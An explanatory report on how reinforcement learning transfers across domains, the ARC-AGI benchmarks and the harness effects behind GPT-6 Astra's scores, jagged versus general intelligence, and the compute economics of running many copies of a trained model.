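Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models in six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation", which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. They started from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and used 3,000 problems from one area at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training in other areas, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only after training in the same area. The pattern was the same for both model sizes. Training in other areas also raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

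The clearest case is the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses clues about, say, the jobs and nationalities of people in a row of houses to work out who lives where. Two models that other teams had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base, with a focus on mathematics, scored 1.0 and 0.6 per cent. Cheng's model of that size, trained on all six areas, scored 39.4 per cent. At 32 billion parameters, the mathematics-focused models scored 0.5 and 1.2 per cent, and Cheng's scored 45.2 per cent. Answers must follow a set format, which may explain part of the gap, but mathematical training clearly had not produced a model that could do these puzzles.

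Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked how the effect of mathematical training depends on size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Within mathematics, the share of wrong answers fell predictably:

$$\log L = -k \log D + E, \qquad k = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

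L is the error rate, D the number of training problems, N the number of parameters and E a constant for each model. The team estimated K<sub>max</sub> at 0.163 and N₀ at 17 billion from base models with up to 32 billion parameters. With these values, training on ten times as many problems would cut the error rate by 10 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 26 per cent in one with 72 billion.

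Scores on programming and science tests stayed almost flat throughout training for models of every size. On zebra puzzles, some of the larger models got worse as training went on. The decline was most noticeable at 14 billion parameters rather than 72 billion, and the test had only 200 puzzles. So mathematical training can probably harm a different kind of reasoning, but these results don't show that the harm grows with model size.

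The choice of problems may partly explain why Tan's team found flat programming scores while Huan and Hu found gains. Tan's team used the mathematics problems from Cheng's collection after Cheng's team had removed most of the easy ones. When Cheng's team trained their smaller model on this harder set instead of the unfiltered one, its score on a mathematics contest rose from 52 to 58 per cent, but its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, fell from 82 to 73 per cent. HumanEval was the only programming test that Tan's team used. The same amount of mathematics can therefore help or hurt programming, depending on which problems developers choose.

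### Building a skill or bringing it out

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference between areas comes from pretraining, the original training on text, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science but few zebra puzzles. A model may therefore already be able to solve many mathematics problems, but unreliably, and practice in another area may be enough to make it more reliable. If the model lacks a skill, it has to practise that skill. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the study did not vary how much of each area the models had seen in pretraining.

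One way to examine it is to allow a model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the base model catches up with the trained one when both have many attempts, training has mainly increased how often the model finds solutions that the base model could already find.

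On AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, the base model with 7 billion parameters caught up with Cheng's trained model at 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, the trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. That supports the hypothesis, but with 32 billion parameters the trained model stayed ahead on AIME too. Lin and colleagues report that ordinary GRPO training raised Qwen3-4B's 64-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME from 37 to 49 per cent, but slightly lowered it on an easier test. Reinforcement learning seems both to make models more reliable on problems they could already solve and to let them solve new ones, and the balance depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

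Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics after training with random rewards, or even with rewards for wrong answers. The effect was much weaker in other model families. This is a problem for research on transfer, because most of these experiments use Qwen models. Comparing a trained model with a copy that had no further training cannot separate the effect of learning mathematics from other effects of training. A stricter control would be a copy that had the same amount of training with random rewards. Only the part of a gain in science or code that exceeds that copy's gain would then count as transfer from mathematics.

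### Learning to use a tool

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from models that can write and run short programs while they work on a problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models to do this on mathematics problems alone. They then gave the models three broader tests: graduate-level science, questions that require applying a theorem, and questions from the web on many subjects. The average scores were:

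| Model size | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 44.7 | 38.7 | 53.2 |
| 32 billion parameters | 51.8 | 46.6 | 62.0 |

Access to the tool made the models worse until they were trained to use it, after which it helped even on subjects the training hadn't covered. Other teams' 7-billion-parameter models, trained with similar methods, averaged between 48.9 and 52.1 on the same tests, so the result doesn't depend on one exact method. The gains on the web questions extended to physics, biology, business and philosophy.

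Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to a habit of using the tool well, not to new knowledge of chemistry or business. A model that has learned to check an algebra problem with a short program can use the same approach to find the pressure of a gas. This is transfer in the full sense, because the model improved on tasks it had not practised. But the gains probably extend only to tasks where the tool is useful, and running a program is little help in interpreting a contract.

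In these experiments, training on mathematics fairly often improves performance in code and quantitative science, but seldom or never in conversation and law. Few of the gains in other subjects come close to the gain in mathematics itself. The claim that the gains transfer to all tasks is false for these models. There is good support for the weaker claim that practice helps on tasks that use similar steps or the same tools.

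### Frontier models and training environments

The models in these experiments have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and are well behind the leading commercial ones. The developers of leading models rarely disclose what a model was trained on, let alone publish a version trained on one subject for comparison. If Cheng's hypothesis about pretraining is right, leading models might show more transfer, because they were pretrained on more text and fewer skills are missing altogether. The similar patterns in Cheng's two model sizes give little sign of such a trend so far.

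Companies report broad success. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its general-purpose reasoning models had reached gold-medal level at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, without specific training for it. Hu and colleagues cite later results from three companies: Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 per cent on the 2025 AIME, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81 per cent on a test of fixing real software, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93 per cent on graduate-level science. These results show that one training method can work in many areas, but they are weak evidence that practice in one area improves performance in another. Developers can provide practice most easily in mathematics, code and science, and a model with no special preparation for a programming contest has still practised programming.

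What developers pay for is another kind of evidence. To train a model on work with many steps, they need an environment it can act in, such as a simulated office program or website. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) separates the environment, which determines what the model can do and what happens as a result, from the task, which sets the goal and the reward. For example, a model can use the same maze to practise finding the exit or patrolling the corridors. Developers can therefore get many tasks from one environment, but to practise bookkeeping, a model still needs something that behaves like bookkeeping software.

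If training on mathematics improved everything equally, nobody would need to build the bookkeeping environment. Epoch AI therefore treats spending on specialized training data as evidence for its "contingent" world, in which each ability requires its own work. The spending suggests that developers expect direct practice to add something that transfer does not, but it doesn't show how much transfer there is. Suppose training on other work raises a model's bookkeeping score from 40 to 60 per cent, and training in a specialized environment would raise it to 75. Transfer would account for 20 of the 35 points, and a company that sells bookkeeping software may still pay for the other 15.

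Strong transfer could even increase spending, since an environment that improves ten kinds of work is worth more than one that improves a single kind. Cheng's results suggest another reason to buy many environments. A model trained on 3,000 problems from each of the six areas did about as well on each area's test as a model trained only on that area, and sometimes better. The areas hardly interfered with one another, so a developer can add them one by one and get a model that is good at all of them, even if training in one area doesn't improve the others.

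Developers could distinguish between the two possibilities by training one model in every environment except, for example, bookkeeping, and another in all of them, then comparing the two on bookkeeping. If the first model came close to the second, and came closer as the number of other environments grew, training would be producing a general ability. If it stayed far behind, the breadth of the best models would depend on how many kinds of work their developers had paid to include.

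## The ARC-AGI tests and the uneven abilities of leading models

Epoch's index and the Hugging Face leaderboard produce one number per model from existing tests. Two formal definitions instead specify what intelligence is, and a single number for each system follows from that. François Chollet, who wrote the second definition, also built a series of tests around it called ARC-AGI. Leading models went from almost zero to almost perfect on the latest test in under six months.

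### Two definitions that give a single number

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled their collection of definitions down to one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. So the formula adds up an agent's performance across all the environments in E, giving more weight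 to simpler ones.

The weights are a problem because no general method can calculate K, and because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a one-word command for chess would give chess a large weight. For this reason, Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in 2015 that the measure is entirely subjective.

Chollet objected to measuring skill at all, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out an average over possible courses of training, his formula is

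$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{average}} \left( \omega_T\, \theta_T\, \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T} \right)$$

For each task T, θ is the level of skill the system reaches and ω is the task's weight. GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that the training examples don't provide. P is how much of the solution was built into the system, and E is how much relevant information it received in training. If two systems differ only in P + E, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the first is four times as intelligent by this measure.

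Chollet's measure of intelligence requires someone to choose the scope, which is the set of tasks to include, and ω, the weight given to each task. He argued for a scope of tasks like those people face, so his number applies to that chosen set.

The two definitions can give very different scores to a language model trained on trillions of tokens. Legg and Hutter's formula measures what the model can do, while Chollet's divides by what it took to acquire those abilities. The AI researcher Joscha Bach sides with Chollet in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, saying that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned better.

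Both formulas also give a number to any system, however uneven its abilities. Two systems with the same number could be good at entirely different things, so neither definition is evidence that one number predicts performance across different tasks.

### Three generations of puzzles

Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. Each task has two to six pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells wide and high, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to let objects fall as if under gravity, or to delete everything except the largest shape. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule and needs only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet designed the tasks this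 way to keep built-in knowledge roughly equal for all solvers.

The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI tasks. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with far more compute.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format, but its tasks combine several rules or give symbols a meaning that holds only within the task. In one public example, a few coloured shapes with holes serve as a legend, and the solver must give every other shape the colour of the legend shape with the same number of holes. Leading models scored under 5 per cent at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries in that year's contest reached 24 per cent.

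*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the puzzles with games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but gets no rules or stated goal. In one public game, the player steers a block through a maze and must discover that certain tiles change a pattern, and that the exit opens only when the pattern matches the one on the door.

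The scoring is unusual, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the baseline. A model's score on a level it completes is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline player needed 10 scores 1 per cent, not 10 per cent. Later levels count more towards the score. People solved all 135 games, but an ordinary player scores well below 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

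Squaring also makes progress look more abrupt. A model that cuts its actions from four times the baseline to twice the baseline raises its score from 6 to 25 per cent. The total is also ambiguous. A score of 62.7 per cent could mean that a model finished every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on levels carrying 63 per cent of the weight and failed the others.

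No model tested reached 1 per cent when the test launched in March 2026. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent. Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

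| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early record | about 20% | under 5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | | | 62.7% or 99.9% |

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

Both of Astra's scores come from the same organisation on the same day. A harness is the software around a model, which decides what the model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two of them. The Standard harness is the same for every model and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarise long histories (compaction). ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a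 setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning raises scores a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with reasoning switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, while the run that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,098.

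Judging by OpenAI's earlier tests, extra thinking probably helps Astra with the Standard harness because it makes up for lost memory. OpenAI's engineers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text it produced to a sixth.

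The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2. The two scores aren't comparable, because Opus 5 earned its score on a set of games that ARC Prize keeps partly secret. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 on the partly secret set. The comparison of Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, which spread widely in September, also mixes harnesses. Like for like, the record rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

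Other teams have got similar jumps without changing any model's parameters. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan their moves. Opus 4.8 played first, the stronger Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the higher score counted. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, reports 99.95 per cent for Opus 5. ARC Prize has not verified Zeng's scores. Keeping the better of two attempts also inflates a result, but it could hardly account for a rise from 1.5 per cent to 99.

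A harness can also contain the solution. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which somebody had built the harness by hand and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Much of the intelligence behind the first score was the programmer's. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, such as OpenAI's adapter.

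Changing the harness changes Astra's score at high effort by 45 points, twice the difference between Sol and Opus 5 with the official harness. A model's parameters do nothing until a program runs them, and no program is neutral, so any claim about how much intelligence a model has must also specify the harness. A harness that discards a model's reasoning handicaps models that rely on it. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the score also reflects the provider's engineering. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it says the harnesses ["answer different evaluation questions"].

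The result is also the best support so far for Aschenbrenner's idea of hobbling. Most of the intelligence that seemed to be missing was already there, and removing the obstacle took no training on the games. But nobody knows which other failures are of the same kind.

### One rising ability or targeted effort

If a single ability determined performance on all three tests, a model that had mastered the first two should do fairly well on the third. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that drop comes from the harness, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 require memory of earlier moves, unlike the grid puzzles in the first two tests. With its memory restored, Sol still scored below the average human tester.

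Very narrow systems can also do well on the older tests. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter model only on ARC data, in about four hours on one chip, and it solved 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. A high score therefore doesn't require general ability. But Cognizant's model scored only 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, whereas large general-purpose models now score above 90 per cent on both tests, which is hard to explain by tricks that work for only one format.

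The most direct evidence concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 there too, but the improvement was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of that genre.

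Greg Kamradt, one of the designers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game may be an isolated lapse and that games with familiar mechanics are a poor test of novelty. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning then agreed that the gain was broad, but much smaller than the ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. A small broad gain and a large one on the publicised test are roughly what one would expect from the transfer experiments with mathematics.

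TNW reports that at its release, Astra scored no higher on Artificial Analysis's index than the model it replaced, and did worse on customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. If a single ability had risen enough to multiply one score by eight, the other scores should have risen too.

ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning. This supports the view that general ability is rising, because the method is general and might help well beyond games. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, controls robots much better than earlier ones, even on tasks it never explicitly trained for. In a simulation with a two-armed robot, it beat most systems built for controlling one. If independent testers confirm this,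 it would be stronger evidence for broad ability than any ARC score, because controlling robots is so different from the work with text and code on which developers spend most.

On balance, the speed with which models closed these gaps is weak evidence about whether intelligence is a single ability. It reflects a scoring rule that squares progress, a harness that hid some of what models could do, probably some targeted training, and a real but smaller general gain.

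### Jaggedness

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for systems that do some things extremely well and fail badly at others. He noted that "it's not always obvious which is which". In people, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. The Indian Express gives an example from the months after AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A software engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

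Karpathy's contrast with people needs a correction, because scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly across models than test scores do across people. Models can be jagged even when their scores correlate perfectly. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 on mathematics and 20, 25 and 30 on everyday judgement. The correlation is 1 and a single number ranks them perfectly, yet all three are jagged. The correlation describes how the models differ from one another, not how uneven each model's abilities are by human expectations.

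The unevenness matters most to people who have to decide when to trust a model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing and marketing a new product, those with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced answers that graders rated about 40 per cent better. Another task looked similar but required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes that changed the meaning of its data. Consultants without AI got it right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for those with GPT-4. The model is now long out of date, but the experiment showed that skilled people couldn't tell from how a task looked whether the model would help or mislead them.

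By April 2025, Mollick was calling the best models "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others (quoted in Willison, 2025). In November 2026, he judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (One Useful Thing, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). His standard was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. That standard leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs.

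Fable worked out, without public instructions, how to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, and wrote six games for it. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter about planned public works, with material from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. Fable also designed and wrote an economics paper, which found that company registrations in Colorado rose about 17 per cent after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1.

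Fable's weaknesses were now lapses of judgment rather than simple errors. The economics paper was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. Its first website about a famously hard literature course taught by W. H. Auden was accurate but joyless, and its second was childish. Mollick had to point out each problem, and Fable then fixed it within minutes. These are one person's impressions of tasks he chose himself, and no human has fully checked the paper.

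The same failure to recognise bad work turned up in a website and in a research paper, so it isn't limited to one subject. A single weakness like this can hold back many kinds of work. Mollick (2025), *The Shape of AI*, discusses such weak points using the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient", which means the one problem that keeps a whole system from advancing. If a model succeeds at each of nine steps in a ten-step job 99 per cent of the time, but at the tenth only 20 per cent, it completes 18 per cent of jobs. If developers raise the tenth step to 99 per cent, it completes 90 per cent. From outside, this would look like a leap in general ability, and it would have the same effect as one on every job that contains that step. Restoring a model's memory did something similar on ARC-AGI-3.

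### Whether human intelligence is general

Calling a model jagged assumes that human abilities are even. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption in a paper summarised in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. They argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess by human standards, but computers play far better, so his skill mainly shows how low the human limit is. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that claim true generality.

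David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for good solutions by trying one candidate after another, without repeats:

$$\sum_f P(y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here f is a problem, which assigns a value to each candidate, and y is the series of values an algorithm has found after m tries. The sum runs over every possible problem, with equal weight. By the theorem, this sum is the same for any two algorithms, a₁ and a₂, so any advantage one has over the other on some problems is offset by a disadvantage on others.

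Prediction works the same way. Two of the eight possible sequences of three binary digits begin with 1, 1. One ends in 1 and the other in 0, so a rule that predicts the pattern will continue and a rule that predicts it will break are each right once.

The theorem is correct, but it depends on counting every problem equally, and nearly all possible problems have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 long binary sequences can be shortened by ten bits or more. Failing on all the patternless problems would not put an intelligence at a disadvantage, since nobody could do better than chance on them. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula because it gives simple environments more weight, which allows some agents to score higher than others.

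Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered a similar argument by saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even under ideal conditions a brain covers only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems. This is true of any finite machine, including the adaptable one they propose, so it can't show that people are more specialised than such machines. They also limit the scope of their own goal, which is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything "important" that people do.

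Hassabis is right about the theorem, but being general over a chosen range of problems doesn't settle how wide the human range is. Carlsen's defeats by computers, or the squirrel that remembers several thousand acorns, are better evidence on that point than any theorem. The theorem does bear on transfer, because it implies that if one method works well on two kinds of task, they must share some structure that the method exploits. Experiments are needed to find out how much structure real tasks share.

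### Separating capability from generality

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues, in Musser's article, that the first large language models were already general although they could do little well, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) worked out how to measure the two properties separately. They sort tasks by difficulty, h, and record the share that agent j solves at each level, ψ. Capability is the area under the resulting curve:

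$$\Psi_j = \int \psi_j(h)\, dh, \qquad S_j = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi_j(h)\, dh - \Psi_j^2}, \qquad \Gamma_j = \frac{1}{S_j}$$

S, the spread, is zero if the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. It grows as the agent fails more easy tasks while solving hard ones. Generality, Γ, is its inverse. For difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
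| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves 80 per cent at every difficulty | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |

The first two agents are equally capable, but only the first one's failures are predictable. The third is more capable than the first but much less general. A manager who uses a strong but uneven model is working with an agent like the third. Like ADELE's demand levels, the measure doesn't depend on the other agents in the sample, so it can be applied to a single agent.

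In a test where the task was to continue a series of letters, two simple programs that looked for regular steps in the alphabet scored high on capability but were less general than most of the 48 people who took it. The programs solved some hard series of the right type but failed easy ones of other types. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), and about 13 per cent did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. In nearly all the data sets, more capable agents were no less general than others. This differs from Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which is about correlations within a group, not how even each member's abilities are.

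The result depends on how difficulty is measured. The maze researchers used features such as size, and for the letter series they used a measure based on the shortest program that produces the series. People who call language models jagged usually rank tasks by how hard they are for people, and by that scale the question about the car is trivial. Since difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for most of Haznitrama's models, a model may look uneven on a human scale even if its failures follow a regular order. People would also look jagged if tasks were ranked by how hard they are for pocket calculators, because multiplying two eight-digit numbers would be among the easiest tasks and recognising a friend's face among the hardest.

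## What it costs to copy a trained model and what many copies add

Training a language model and running each copy cost money, although copying the trained model seems cheap because it is a file.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, shows how far apart these costs are. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took some 31 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips. If an hour on one chip costs $2, an assumed round figure, the costs are:

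| | What it takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 31 million chip-hours | $62 million |
| Duplicating the file | 810 gigabytes, about 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection | The price of a disk |
| Running it | 16 chips, to hold the file in memory | $32 an hour |

Duplication is almost free, so the copying claim depends on the last row and on how much work people get for that money.

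### Hanson's uploads and Bostrom's three advantages

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out the economics of copied minds. He imagined that people learn to scan a brain and simulate each of its small parts well enough for the whole to behave like the original. He called the result an upload, and later an emulation or "em". People could make one without understanding how thinking works, just as a programmer can move software to a new type of computer without understanding what it does. A copy of a contract lawyer would already have the lawyer's training and could start work at once.

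Hanson then asked what such lawyers would earn. An upload might agree to a copy if the copy's wages would pay for its hardware and a life it found worth living. Even if only a few uploads thought this way, they could keep copying themselves until wages for contract lawyers fell close to that minimum. A large share of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one person. Gizmodo quotes a later version of the argument, which amounts to a formula. Apart from a small premium to attract competing workers, the wage falls to

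$$w = h + \frac{F}{n}$$

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one copy, F is the cost of training for the job, and n is the number of trained copies. If F is Llama's $62 million, 100 copies would each have to earn back $620,000. With 100,000 copies, the share is $620 each, or 7 cents an hour over a year of continuous work. From there on nearly all the cost is h, and making more copies does little to lower it.

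In a message that Finney (2000) quotes, Hanson says that cheap copying of uploads would push wages down even if uploads thought no faster than people, though they might. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ways to outdo human minds: thinking the same thoughts faster, combining a great many minds, and thinking better than any human can. Copying provides only the many minds needed for the second. Bostrom expected numbers to help most with problems that people can split into parts and check separately. Hanson warned that copies of one mind would think too much alike for occupations that depend on creativity. Researchers can now test both ideas on language models.

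### How many copies the training compute could run

In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about 6, because the program must also work backwards through the network to find out how to change each parameter, which costs twice as much as the forward calculation. With N parameters and D training tokens, the compute used for training could therefore generate

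$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

tokens. The size of the model cancels out. Training on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as generating 45 trillion. At 50 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as people read, one copy writes about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens would keep some 28,500 copies busy for a year. If the training took three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once, or about 114,000.

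According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that the number of copies of a new leading model would be in the "millions". By the formula, for a million copies to run at 50 tokens a second, the model would have to be trained for three months on about 130 trillion tokens, or with an equivalent amount of reinforcement learning.

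This arithmetic assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as in training, which they usually don't. A model generates one token at a time, and the chips have to read the parameters from memory again for each one. Operators therefore serve many conversations together, so that each reading of the parameters is shared among them. A "copy" in this sense is usually one of many conversations using the same set of parameters, rather than a separate file. If Llama's 16 chips did arithmetic as fast as they did in training, they could run about 135 copies at 50 tokens a second each, for 24 cents an hour per copy.

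Memory then becomes the limit. The model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation, which for Llama take up about half a megabyte per token. After loading the 810-gigabyte file, the chips have about 470 gigabytes left. That is enough for 135 conversations of about 6,700 tokens each, but for only seven at Llama's maximum of 128,000 tokens. With only seven running, each copy costs about $4.60 an hour, 19 times as much as with 135. Newer designs store less per token, but agents that work for hours need long conversations.

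Agents also read far more than they write. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a customer-service agent took in 57 tokens for every token it produced. If a model processed all of that text from scratch, the number of copies would fall from 28,500 to about 490. Most of the text is earlier conversation, so storing the results avoids much of the repeated processing, but the stored results take up the same scarce memory.

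Epoch AI makes a similar comparison in *Train Once, Deploy Many* (2025). Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, but running one instance takes only a few dozen. At 30 chips each, 30,000 chips could run 1,000 instances. That is consistent with 114,000 copies if each instance serves about a hundred conversations at once.

Anthropic published a count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This is close to 28,500 only by coincidence. The two figures can't be compared directly because Anthropic doesn't disclose how large its models are or how much text it trained them on, the count leaves out its customers, and an agent waiting for a test to finish uses hardly any compute. But the count confirms that one company can keep tens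 of thousands of copies at work.

### When twice as many copies do twice as much

Epoch AI argues that copying gives AI an economic advantage that human workers lack. Call the compute spent on training T and the compute spent on running copies I. Epoch assumes that doubling I doubles output, and that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in T by raising I by a factor of 10<sup>c</sup>. Together these imply that

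$$\text{output} \propto I \cdot T^{c}$$

Epoch's earlier work puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both training and inference compute would then quadruple output, because there would be twice as many copies and each would use its compute twice as efficiently. Epoch acknowledges that the trade-off between training and inference typically holds over only a few orders of magnitude, so the extra returns would eventually run out.

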